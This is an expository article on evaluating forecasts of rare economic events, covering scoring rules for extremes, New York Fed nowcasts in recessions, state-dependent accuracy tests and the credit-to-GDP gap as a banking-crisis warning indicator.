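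The counts for heat records explain the reversal. The physics-based model predicted 1.52 times as many records as occurred, yet it missed 47% of the actual records, and 65% of its predicted records were false alarms. Aurora predicted only 0.38 times as many as occurred and missed 73%, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. Scoring only the actual records ignores the physics-based model's many false alarms, while Taggart's score counts a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, all four models contained roughly the same information about extremes, so most of the disagreement was about how readily a model should predict a record. Taggart's ranking therefore needs adjusting for anyone who considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm. The researchers leave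 open whether a more suitable score exists for single-number forecasts of extremes.

### What scores cannot detect in the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no average score can assess some properties of extremes. One is the tail index, which describes how slowly the chance of ever larger outcomes falls. Mixing even a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into a light-tailed one gives the mixture the index of the heavy tail. The index jumps at once, whereas expected scores change gradually with the share. At some share, the two indices must therefore receive the same expected score although only one is correct, so no scoring function can always identify the right index.

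Asking for the whole distribution doesn't remove the problem. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a heavier tail, and M a mixture with a small share λ of F and the rest of G. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes come from B. If outcomes came from M, a proper score would favour M over G:

(1 − λ) S(M, G) + λ S(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G, G) + λ S(G, F)

Since S(M, F) cannot be lower than S(F, F), it follows that

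S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ / (1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The left side is the expected penalty for stating M when G is true. It shrinks to zero as λ does, although M keeps the heavy tail of F for every λ above zero. This holds for every proper score, including the weighted ones. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who states a risk of one in a thousand when the true risk is one in a million overstates it a thousandfold, but the expected penalty is only about 0.000001.

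Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme features, such as a high quantile (for example, the level that outcomes exceed in 1% of periods), are easier to score. An evaluator can therefore reasonably ask for the chance that outcomes will exceed a level they have sometimes reached in the past, but should not expect to establish from scores how bad the worst case could be.

### Few observations in the tail

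Even for questions that can be answered with scores, weighting the scores towards the tail may make it harder to find the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues examined this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between two average scores is larger than chance would explain. In one simulation, the true distribution had heavier tails than the rival forecast, which was normal. When the threshold lay far out in the tail, a one-sided test detected the better forecast much more often with the ordinary logarithmic score than with the weighted scores. In theory, this is because the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of their likelihoods, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. A weighted score discards some of this information.

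They then designed a simulation to suit the weighted scores, with 100 observations and forecasts that differed only for positive values. The true distribution had a heavy tail. One forecast was normal, and the other was an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution, so the mixture was better under any proper score. As the threshold rose, the weighted tests favored the mixture less often, and eventually almost never. Tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score increasingly favored the worse, normal forecast.

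This happens because the samples contain few or no observations above a high threshold. If there are none, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the tail, and the one who gave it less scores better. In the inflation example, a forecaster who rules out inflation above 3% would score a perfect zero in each of the 18 ordinary years and beat the honest forecaster. Threshold weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it does not solve the problem of a record without shocks. The problem was milder in the US data, where differences between models were generally less statistically significant under the threshold-weighted CRPS than under the ordinary one.

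### Grouping cases by forecast

Lerch and colleagues advise evaluators who want to examine particular cases to group them by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. In the 2% example, the indicator forecasts a 20% chance of a shock after an alarm and a 1.05% chance otherwise, which exactly matches how often shocks follow. If an evaluator looks only at the two months with shocks, the average forecast is 10.5%, and the indicator seems to have badly underestimated the risk.

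*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows the same effect in forecasts of supermarket sales. Expected sales are always above zero, so every item that sold nothing on a given day looks overestimated, while the best-selling items tend to look underestimated. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts show this pattern. The fair check is to take all the items forecast to sell about ten and see whether they sold about ten on average.

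Grouping by forecast is a sound way to check calibration, but it can mislead when an evaluator uses it to choose the cases for comparing two forecasters. Taggart imagines an agency comparing two systems' forecasts of heavy rain, where the second system's developers see the first system's forecast before issuing their own. If the agency counts only hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, the second system's developers can add an hour to the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than the first system's forecast. If the agency counts only hours in which the first system forecasts at least 20 mm, that system's developers can avoid any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

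A safer choice is a condition that neither forecaster controls and both can observe beforehand, such as high inflation in the previous quarter. Scoring forecasts separately under such conditions is called state-conditional evaluation. A proper score remains proper under this method because forecasters already know the condition when they state their probabilities, so they gain nothing by exaggerating those probabilities.

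## Nowcasts that beat a simple average only in recessions

The clearest measured case of an indicator whose value lies in rare periods is the nowcast, an estimate of economic growth in the current quarter. The evidence comes from economists who score forecasts separately for expansions and recessions. In the United States, the first official estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, appears about a month after the quarter ends. A nowcasting model uses data that come out sooner, such as monthly figures on industrial production, and its estimate changes as new figures arrive. A nowcast can therefore show that a recession has begun before the official figures do.

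### The New York Fed's model

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing weekly nowcasts of US growth in 2016 and later reconstructed what its model would have estimated from 2002 onwards. The model estimates growth from a few common factors, which capture the movements that many economic series share.

*New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares the nowcasts with a baseline that requires no skill, the average growth rate since 1970. It covers 74 quarters, from early 2002 to mid-2020. Each quarter has 21 nowcasts, running from 20 weeks before the first official estimate to the week of its release. The table gives mean squared errors up to the end of 2019, before the pandemic, with growth measured in percent at an annual rate.

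| Weeks before first official estimate | Expansions: nowcast / average | 2007–09 recession: nowcast / average | All quarters: nowcast / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.79 / 2.21 | 22.34 / 28.92 | 5.60 / 4.80 |
| 10 | 2.83 / 2.21 | 7.77 / 28.66 | 3.31 / 4.78 |
| 0 | 2.16 / 2.21 | 2.24 / 28.66 | 2.17 / 4.78 |

In expansions, the nowcast was at best about as accurate as the historical average, and only in the last four weeks or so. Twenty weeks ahead, its squared error was 72% higher than the average's. In the recession, its squared error was 92% lower than the average's in the final week, 73% lower ten weeks ahead and 23% lower twenty weeks ahead. Siliverstovs's figure for recessions, a reduction of about 90%, therefore holds in the final week but not ten or twenty weeks ahead.

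Over the 72 quarters before the pandemic, the final nowcast's error was 55% lower than the simple average's, but 98% of that improvement came from the 7 quarters of recession. The 55% figure therefore understates the improvement during the recession and overstates it in ordinary quarters, when it was about 2%.

The historical average is easy to beat in a recession because it hardly changes. Siliverstovs also tested an autoregressive model, which predicts growth from growth in the previous two quarters and so reacts to a downturn once it appears in the official figures. In the recession, this model had a squared error of 20.22 in the final weeks, so the nowcast's error was still 89% lower. In expansions, the autoregressive model did about 19% worse than the historical average.

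### The same pattern in 216 series

A single recession and a single variable would be weak evidence. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, ran a similar comparison on 216 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2018, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and exchange rates. They compared a model that used only the last four values of a series with one that also used five common factors drawn from 102 of the series, so the models differed only in whether they included information from the wider economy. They fitted both models to the data up to the end of 1984 and forecast each series one, two and four quarters ahead. They then added a quarter of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until mid-2018.

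| Quarters ahead | Factor model better, all quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% of series | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

The factors usually improve forecasts in recessions and worsen them in expansions. Over all quarters combined, they appear to have no value because they help with about half the series and hurt with the rest. For 67% to 81% of the series, depending on the horizon, the full-sample score overstated the factor model's performance in expansions and understated it in recessions.

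Forecasts of US growth four quarters ahead are a typical example. The factor model's root mean squared error was 9% lower than the simpler model's overall, but 23% higher in expansions and 24% lower in recessions. For hours worked, it was 11% lower overall, 20% higher in expansions and 25% lower in recessions. In both cases, choosing by the full-sample score would mean using a model that does worse most of the time.

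There are exceptions. For consumer prices one quarter ahead, the two models tied in expansions, and the factor model's typical error was 34% *higher* in recessions. The factor model also tended to do badly on exchange rates in both expansions and recessions. Extra information doesn't always become valuable in a crisis, so a supporter of an indicator has to show that it does for the variable in question.

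The forecasts cover only three recessions, and Siliverstovs and Wochner call this small number a major drawback of splitting the sample. When they started the forecasts in 1980 instead, adding two more recessions, they found the same pattern. But all 216 series cover the same few recessions, so they are not 216 independent tests.

### Whether pessimism explains the gains

Both studies use the recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose committee decides retrospectively when US recessions began and ended. In December 2008, the committee announced that a recession had begun a year earlier. Scoring forecasts on recession quarters is therefore event-conditional evaluation, which again raises the forecaster's dilemma, the objection that such scoring favours pessimists.

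The published errors allow a rough check. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the current quarter and simply subtracts d points from the historical average every time. Over any group of quarters, this changes the mean squared error by

d² − 2dm

where m is the average amount by which the historical average exceeds actual growth in those quarters. If the historical average is about right in expansions, m is zero there and the subtraction costs d². In a recession, m is large and the subtraction pays. The table finds the d that would cost the pessimist as much in expansions as the nowcast lost there, and then compares their gains in a recession where growth is four points below the historical average (m = 4).

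| Weeks ahead | Nowcast's extra error in expansions | Subtraction with the same cost | Pessimist's gain in recession | Nowcast's gain in recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.58 | 1.26 points | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.79 points | 5.7 | 20.9 |
| 0 | None | None | None | 26.4 |

Twenty weeks ahead, blind pessimism would have done better than the nowcast in the recession while losing the same amount of accuracy in expansions, as long as m is above about 3.3. The nowcast's 23% advantage at that range is therefore no evidence of skill. Ten weeks ahead, the nowcast's gain in the recession was almost four times that of blind pessimism, and in the final week the nowcast gained a great deal in the recession without losing accuracy in expansions. Blind pessimism cannot explain those results. The recession scores are informative here only because the expansion scores are reported with them.

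Hindsight could also have influenced the model's design. The New York Fed reconstructed the nowcasts for 2007–09 from the data available at the time, but its economists built the model after the crisis, knowing what had happened. The pandemic was the first recession during which the model was in live use. By the same published errors, its total squared error for the first two quarters of 2020 was 11% lower than the historical average's twenty weeks ahead, 96% lower ten weeks ahead and 72% lower in the final week. The advantage at shorter range therefore held in live use, though only two quarters were tested.

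In the live test, the model detected the shock only after it had begun. In early March 2020, its estimates showed no sign of a severe recession. Its estimate for the second quarter fell sharply only from mid-April, when restrictions had already crippled the economy, though that was still more than three months before the first official estimate.

### How one quarter can decide a comparison

Squaring the errors gives extreme quarters much more weight than ordinary ones. In the second quarter of 2020, the US economy shrank at an annual rate of 31.7%. When the historical average is used as the forecast, the two pandemic quarters together produce as much squared error as about 565 typical expansion quarters. They account for 78% of the forecast's total squared error, though they are only 2 of the 74 quarters in the sample.

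The effect on the ranking is clearest twenty weeks ahead. Up to the end of 2019, the nowcast's mean squared error at that range was 16.5% higher than the historical average's, but with the two pandemic quarters included, it was 5.4% lower than the average's. Siliverstovs traced the reversal to a single observation, the second quarter of 2020.

Yet the model had not foreseen the collapse at that range. If one forecast for the quarter had been 3% growth and another 1%, neither would have warned anyone of a fall of 31.7%. But their squared errors would have been about 1,204 and 1,069, giving the second forecast an advantage of 135. The nowcast's accumulated deficit over the previous 72 quarters was only about 57. A forecast that happened to be two points lower in one quarter could therefore offset those 18 years of worse performance more than twice over.

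The extreme quarter also distorted the comparison between lead times. Before the pandemic, nowcasts became steadily more accurate as the release date approached. With the pandemic included, the most accurate were made 7 to 12 weeks ahead, because the model's estimates for the second quarter of 2020 were close to the actual figure in May and then became too optimistic. Someone who took these averages at face value would ignore the last six weeks of data.

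*The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (Siliverstovs) reports a similar pattern in the euro area for a model that uses five monthly indicators. Over the whole period from 2006 to 2019, the model's squared error was 61% lower than the historical average's, but in expansions it was 33% higher. The historical average's squared error was 32.5 times as large in recessions as in expansions. Adding three quarters of 2020 raised that ratio to 371.

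Deleting the extreme quarters would remove the ones people want the indicator for. A better safeguard is to plot the running total of the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors. A steady slope means one forecast is regularly better, while a jump means the advantage comes from a single quarter. An evaluator can then ask whether the better forecast in that quarter was accurate enough to have changed anyone's decision. The nowcast passes this test ten weeks ahead but not twenty.

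### Conditions that people can observe beforehand

Even a sound result for recessions is hard to use, since nobody in early 2008 could look up whether the economy was in one. State-conditional evaluation avoids this problem by splitting the periods according to something known at the time, such as how easily firms can borrow. But it is hard to decide which readings count as abnormal.

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, developed a test that estimates the line from the data. For each period, it takes the baseline's squared error minus the rival forecast's, so a positive value means that the rival did better. It then fits

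difference = μ + θ × 1{S ≥ γ} + noise

where S is the observable condition, γ is the threshold, and 1{S ≥ γ} is 1 if the condition is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The rival's average advantage is μ below the threshold and μ + θ above it. If the two forecasts are equally good everywhere, both μ and θ are zero.

1. The researcher picks a candidate value of γ, estimates μ and θ, and calculates a statistic that measures how far they are from zero.
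2. The researcher repeats this for every candidate between the 15th and 85th percentiles of S.
3. The test statistic is the largest of the results, or an average of them.
4. Trying many thresholds makes a large value more likely by chance, so the researcher simulates how large the statistic would get if there were no real difference, and requires the actual one to exceed nearly all of the simulated ones.

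A test of average accuracy can miss this kind of difference entirely. In one set of simulations, one forecast was better than the other in half of the periods and worse by the same amount in the other half. The standard test detected a difference in about 5% of samples, the rate expected by chance, no matter how large the difference was. The new test detected it more often as the difference grew.

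The method has limits that matter for rare shocks. It can't test a condition that holds less than 15% of the time, and the 2007–09 recession made up only about 10% of the pre-pandemic quarters in the New York Fed comparison. In simulations with only 50 periods and no real difference, the version that takes the largest statistic falsely reported a difference 13% to 14% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

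### Two answers about stock returns

Economic indicators don't always beat a simple average in bad times. *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2020), an earlier version of the study, used data from 1940 to 2017 to compare forecasts of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over a safe investment, with a simple average of past premiums. Models with economic predictors did significantly worse than the average when stock market volatility was high. When volatility was low, some did slightly better, including one based on the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

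The 2021 version covers 1966 to 2011 and uses monthly GDP growth as the condition. In this version, the term spread's squared error was 4.8% lower than the simple average's in months of low growth and 4.1% higher in other months. The standard test found no significant overall difference, with a p-value of 0.57, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 57% of the time. The new test gave a p-value of 0.02.

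The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the samples differ and low growth is not the same as high volatility. But crises often bring both, so a researcher can find either that the term spread helps in a crisis or that it doesn't, depending on how they measure the crisis. The researcher has to choose between growth and volatility, because the test estimates only the threshold.

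There are other reasons to treat the second result with caution. The researchers tested seven predictors, and only the term spread gave a significant difference in accuracy. If the seven tests were independent and none of the predictors worked, the chance of at least one reaching a p-value of 0.02 would be about 13%. The monthly growth series is also a later reconstruction, from a January 2021 edition, so it was not available to investors in the 1970s. Odendahl and colleagues describe their analysis as after-the-fact, and note that Harvey and colleagues found no such periods for the term spread when using a method designed for real-time detection.

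In their second application, the result depended on the threshold. They forecast US industrial production from 1971 to 2019 and defined the state by an index of financial conditions, where zero is average and higher values mean tighter credit. Adding new orders for durable goods to the model reduced its squared error by about 3% when the index was above 0.767, which happened in 16% of months, and raised it by about 10% otherwise. With the usual threshold of zero, they detected no benefit in months of tight credit. The higher threshold may be right, but they found it by searching the same data on which it performs well, so only new data can confirm it.

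### Naming the conditions in advance

The nowcast studies confirm that poor performance in calm periods is not enough to reject an indicator. The stock market studies show how easily this argument can protect an indicator that does not work. If it fails when volatility is high, its supporters can say they meant low growth, and if it then fails when growth is low, they can say growth was not low enough. If they test ten conditions and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent.

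The claim "it works in a crisis" can be tested only if its supporters say beforehand which condition they mean and what its threshold is. They also need to fix the lead time and the baseline, since the New York Fed's model was 72% worse than the historical average in expansions at one lead time and slightly better at another. A testable claim for that model might cover the next ten quarters that start with the financial conditions index above 0.767. It could say that nowcasts made ten weeks before the official estimate will have a lower mean squared error over those quarters than both the historical average and the autoregressive model, with or without the most extreme quarter. Supporters who think several conditions are plausible can list them all, and Odendahl and colleagues describe how to extend their test to allow for that.

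Such a commitment can mean a long wait. If the condition holds in 16% of quarters, ten such quarters take about 16 years to accumulate. A broader condition lets us judge the indicator sooner but is less closely tied to the shock. Low growth, as the stock market study defined it, held in about 225 of 552 months, and 148 of those were outside any recession. For a new indicator, a broad condition is probably still the better choice, because a claim that nobody can check for 16 years protects against error little better than an untestable one.

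## Banking-crisis indicators and the cost of a false alarm

Banking crises are rarer than recessions. In the countries studied in *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), they occurred once every 20 to 25 years on average. A central bank that tested an indicator only on its own country would have one or two crises to learn from. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts 164 crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, although only five countries had more than two. Central banks therefore pool the records of many countries, and they have had to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more crisis.

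### Turning credit growth into an alarm

In the late 1990s the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart developed the signals approach, which Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000), extended. It works in three steps:

1. The researcher takes an indicator that tends to behave unusually before crises and sets a threshold for it.
2. An alarm counts as correct if a crisis follows within a fixed window, often two or three years, and as false otherwise.
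3. The researcher tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate.

An uninformative indicator has a ratio of about 1.

The best-known indicator of this kind is the credit-to-GDP gap. In many countries, the debt of households and firms has grown faster than GDP for decades, so a high ratio of credit to GDP does not by itself signal danger. The gap is the difference between this ratio and its own slow trend. Economists usually estimate the trend with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which finds the values τ that minimise

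Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ − τₜ₋₁) − (τₜ₋₁ − τₜ₋₂)]²

where y is the ratio. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises changes in its slope. For business cycles in quarterly data, λ is usually 1,600. The credit gap uses 400,000, on the assumption that financial cycles last about four times as long (1,600 × 4⁴ is roughly 410,000). The filter is also "one-sided", meaning that the trend at each date depends only on data up to that date.

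A false alarm from the credit gap can lead banks to hold capital they do not need. *The credit gap as a real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (Msiska, Sikhosana and Vermeulen, 2026) describes how the gap guides a buffer of extra capital that banks must hold under the international Basel III rules. The suggested buffer is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points, and rises in a straight line to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points.

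One country's data are not enough to set the threshold. Britain, for example, had banking crises in 1991 and 2007, so an indicator's hit rate there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018) that a threshold of 9 points would have caught both crises. A threshold above 11.5 points would have missed the 2007 crisis, reducing the hit rate to 50%.

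### Testing every threshold at once

An evaluator who does not know the right threshold can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates, and the plotted points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014), from the Bank for International Settlements, traces the name to radar signal analysis in the Second World War. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a crisis is higher than one from a calm period. It is 0.5 for an uninformative indicator and 1 for a perfect one.

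Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, used this area to compare ten indicators in 26 economies, with data from 1980 onwards. They also set two requirements that come from how governments work:

- **Timing.** The alarm should sound between five years and six quarters before the crisis. Banks have a year to build up the capital buffer, and officials usually watch a trend for a while before acting. But an alarm that comes too early can lose political support. Spain introduced a system of precautionary loan provisions in 2000 and weakened it in 2004, partly under pressure from banks.
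- **Stability.** The indicator should not become less accurate as the crisis approaches, because officials cannot act on an alarm that switches on and off.

The two best indicators were the credit gap and the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit* (Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy, 2024) summarises the results. The debt service ratio had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.94 in the last four quarters before a crisis, when it is probably too late to prepare, and 0.82 to 0.91 six to ten quarters ahead. The credit gap stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 throughout the five years before a crisis, so it was the better indicator at long range.

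The requirements changed the assessment of other indicators. In the 2012 draft, which covered 25 crises, GDP growth had a respectable area of 0.75 to 0.79 when a crisis at any time in the next five years counted as a success. When Drehmann and Juselius tested each quarter before the crisis separately, almost all of that apparent skill disappeared. Property prices failed the stability requirement. In Aldasoro and colleagues' 2018 figures, the area for the property price gap dropped from 0.72 two years before a crisis to 0.43 in the last quarter before it, because prices had often started to fall by then.

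### Later tests of the credit gap

Aldasoro and colleagues studied 30 crises in up to 42 economies and found that a threshold of 9 points caught 80% of them, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.257, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 21%. As a rule of thumb, they put the chance of a crisis within three years of an alarm at around 50%. The area under the curve was 0.80 one quarter ahead of a crisis and 0.77 three years ahead, compared with 0.84 and 0.69 for the debt service ratio. As in 2014, the debt service ratio did better one quarter ahead and worse three years ahead, though its advantage close to a crisis had shrunk.

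The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because a crisis counted as caught if the gap was above the threshold in any of the 12 quarters before it. An alarm with an independent 20% chance of sounding each quarter would catch 93% of crises by this rule and have a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.215, which is better than the credit gap's. The comparison is unfair to the gap, which moves too slowly to get 12 separate chances. But it means the evidence for the gap comes from the quarter-by-quarter areas, which do not have this flaw, rather than from the 80%.

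In the 2018 study, the gap for June 2017 was above 9 points in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland, which counted as an alarm for each. Laeven and Valencia list no systemic banking crisis in any of them since. If each alarm had meant an independent 50% chance of a crisis, the chance of four false alarms would have been about 6%. Switzerland came closest when Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, failed in 2023, but this was almost six years after the alarm and did not meet the database's definition of a systemic crisis. New capital rules may have prevented some crises, in which case the alarms were useful even though they count as false, but the outcomes alone cannot show whether that happened.

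Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, warned that the credit-to-GDP gap officials see at the time differs from the one later data show. In South Africa, Msiska and colleagues found that the credit ratio looked 5 to 10 percentage points higher in real time than after revisions, mainly because statisticians later raised their estimates of GDP. They still recommend the standard gap, which correctly predicted 75% of the turning points in the country's financial cycle since 1980. This is weaker evidence than predicting crises that well would be, because economists measure the financial cycle itself largely from credit and property prices.

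Past credit levels also affect the trend for a long time. SEACEN's *Credit where credit is due*, from a research centre for Asian central banks, cites simulations in which a break in the trend took 20 years to fade. After Spain's credit boom and bust, its gap in 2017 was −50.7 points, so credit would have had to rise by almost 60 points relative to its trend to trigger the alarm. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025), in *Forecast-based credit-to-GDP gaps*, try to make the gap more timely by adding forecasts of credit. Their versions predict the early stages of a credit boom well, though accuracy varies between countries and it is harder to predict which booms will end in a crisis.

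The debt service ratio can be calculated without estimating a trend, and Drehmann and colleagues extended it back to 1920 for ten countries. Two years before a crisis, its area under the curve over the full century was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for three-year growth in the credit ratio, a simpler relative of the gap. Before the Second World War, credit growth did slightly better, with 0.70 against 0.67 for the debt service ratio. Both indicators are informative over the long run, but their scores are well below the near-perfect ones from the decades after 1980.

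### Why the least noisy alarm can miss most crises

Kaminsky and Reinhart's rule of choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio has a serious flaw. Minimising that ratio is the same as maximising precision, the share of alarms that a shock follows, and the easiest way to raise precision is to sound the alarm only in the most extreme cases. The table shows this for an invented indicator whose readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in calm months and on 1.5 before a shock. The area under its ROC curve is 0.86, slightly better than the credit gap's, and the base rate is 2%.

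| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 15.9% | 0.23 | 8% |
| 2 | 31% | 2.3% | 0.07 | 22% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50% |

The ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises, so the rule would select the highest available threshold and miss at least 93% of shocks. In real data, the search stops at some point, but often only because too few crises remain to detect.

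Aldasoro and colleagues avoid this by considering only thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises. This is a sensible fix, but the two-thirds minimum is arbitrary. Applied to the table, it would select a threshold of about 1, where eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

### When it pays to act on an alarm

In the 2% example, the alarm sounds in 5% of months and catches half of the shocks. Suppose a month of precautions costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent if a shock occurred. The table gives the average monthly cost of several policies as a percentage of that loss.

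| Policy | Cost of precautions | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always act | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Act on the alarms | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Act on random alarms, in 5% of months | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Act only before shocks (perfect foresight) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Acting on the alarms costs a quarter less than never acting, even though four out of five are false, but acting on random alarms is worse than never acting.

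The result depends on the cost ratio c, the cost of precautions divided by the loss they prevent. Acting on the alarms costs 0.05c + 0.01, never acting costs 0.02, and always acting costs c. Acting on the alarms is therefore better than never acting if c is below 20%, and better than always acting if c is above about 1.05%. These limits are the probabilities of a shock with and without an alarm. Acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a shock exceeds the cost ratio, so an indicator is useful only to people whose cost ratio lies between the two probabilities.

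The cost of precautions should be compared with the loss they prevent, which may be less than the whole loss from a shock. If precautions cost 12% of the whole loss and prevent all of it, the alarms are worth acting on. If they prevent only half, they cost 24% of the loss prevented, and ignoring the alarms is cheaper. Drehmann and Juselius's version of the calculation includes how effective the precautions are.

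The same reasoning gives a threshold for the invented indicator. At a cost ratio of 10%, the monthly costs of using thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 are 2.3%, 1.7% and 1.9% of the loss, so 2 is best and 1 is worse than never acting. At a cost ratio of 2%, the monthly costs are 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.9%, so 1 is best. Under the noise-to-signal rule, the threshold would be 3 in both cases.

Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, put such preferences into the choice of threshold. For 18 rich countries, they looked for warnings of asset price booms that ended in serious economic harm. Their policymaker has a loss function

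θ × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missed events. Ignoring the indicator costs θ if the policymaker never acts and 1 − θ if they always do. The indicator's "usefulness" is the smaller of these two numbers minus the loss with the indicator. If the result is negative, the policymaker would do better without it.

The weight θ is easy to misread because it applies to rates, not numbers of events. Setting θ to 0.5 selects the same threshold as the Peirce score, a threshold that allows very many false alarms per hit when shocks are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a θ of 0.5 corresponds to a cost ratio of 2%, while a cost ratio of 10% corresponds to a θ of about 0.16. Evaluators should therefore work out θ from the costs instead of choosing a value that seems balanced.

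The costs are hard to estimate. Laeven and Valencia put the median loss of output around a banking crisis in high-income countries at about 32% of a year's GDP, but other shocks cause part of that loss, and nobody knows how much of it a capital buffer would prevent. Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation in which realistic assumptions could justify giving weight almost only to missed crises or almost only to false alarms. This is a good reason to report the range of cost ratios for which an indicator helps, such as 1% to 20%, so that each user can check whether their own ratio falls inside it.

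Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) point out that the thresholds that would have worked best in the past change erratically as new data arrive, and that they fit past crises at the expense of predicting future ones. One of their remedies is to set the threshold in advance from preferences alone. If a model outputs a probability, the threshold is the cost ratio, which can be set without data on past crises, though those data are still needed to check whether the probabilities are right.

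### What four hits in five crises can show

Suppose an indicator has caught four of five crises, a hit rate of 80%. A standard 95% interval for its true hit rate runs from about 28% to 99.5%, so it could be a poor indicator or an almost perfect one. The interval leaves out rates that would make the record very surprising. If the true rate were 28%, the chance of four or more hits in five would be about 2.5%, and if it were 99.5%, the chance of four or fewer would also be about 2.5%.

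Britain's two hits in two crises are compatible with any true hit rate above about 16%. The credit gap's 24 hits in 30 crises are compatible with a rate between 61% and 92%, which is narrow enough to be useful. But this range assumes that each crisis is a separate test of the indicator.

### Whether 2008 was one crisis or twelve

Pooling data across countries gives a larger sample of relevant crises only if the crises are independent of one another and alike. The 2008 global financial crisis tests both assumptions.

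Banking crises in different countries are clearly not independent. To compare indicators on the same data, Aldasoro and colleagues used a smaller sample of 19 crises, 12 of them from 2008. That sample covers at most 27 countries. If each country had a crisis every 20 years, independently of the others, a three-year period would have about four crises on average, and the chance of 12 or more would be about one in a thousand. Laeven and Valencia find that banking crises come in waves because countries share the same shocks and their banks lend to each other.

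If the crises in a wave resemble one another, an indicator that catches one will probably catch others, so the twelve provide less evidence than twelve separate crises would. Let ρ be the correlation between hits within the 2008 wave, and treat the other seven crises as independent. The number of independent crises that would give an equally precise hit rate is then

19 / [1 + ρ × (151/19 − 1)]

where 151 is 12² plus seven times 1². With ρ at zero, this is 19. With ρ at 0.3, it is about 6, and if the whole wave stands or falls together it is about 2.4. The credit gap caught 15 of the 19. Treated as independent, they give an interval of 54% to 94%. Five hits in six, a similar hit rate with the smaller effective number, give 36% to nearly 100%. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but even a modest correlation removes most of what pooling seemed to add.

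The evidence on whether crises are alike is mixed. The household debt service ratio signalled four of the six crises before 2000 and nine of the thirteen afterwards. These shares are almost the same, which supports pooling crises from different periods, but six crises are too few to rule out a large difference. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, studied 15 countries over nearly 150 years and found that the 2008 crisis did not dominate their results. They also found that the best trend was much less smooth than the one in the Basel rules, so the gap regulators use may suit recent decades better than the longer record.

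One argument against pooling is that most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in 2026 began outside the financial sector, many with the fall in oil prices from late 2014. The credit gap is meant to detect lending booms, so there is no particular reason to expect it to rise before an oil shock. Aldasoro and colleagues also left out crises that originated abroad, including Switzerland's in 2008. This is fair when testing whether the gap detects domestic problems, but the resulting hit rate applies only to domestic crises, and officials do not know beforehand which kind the next one will be.

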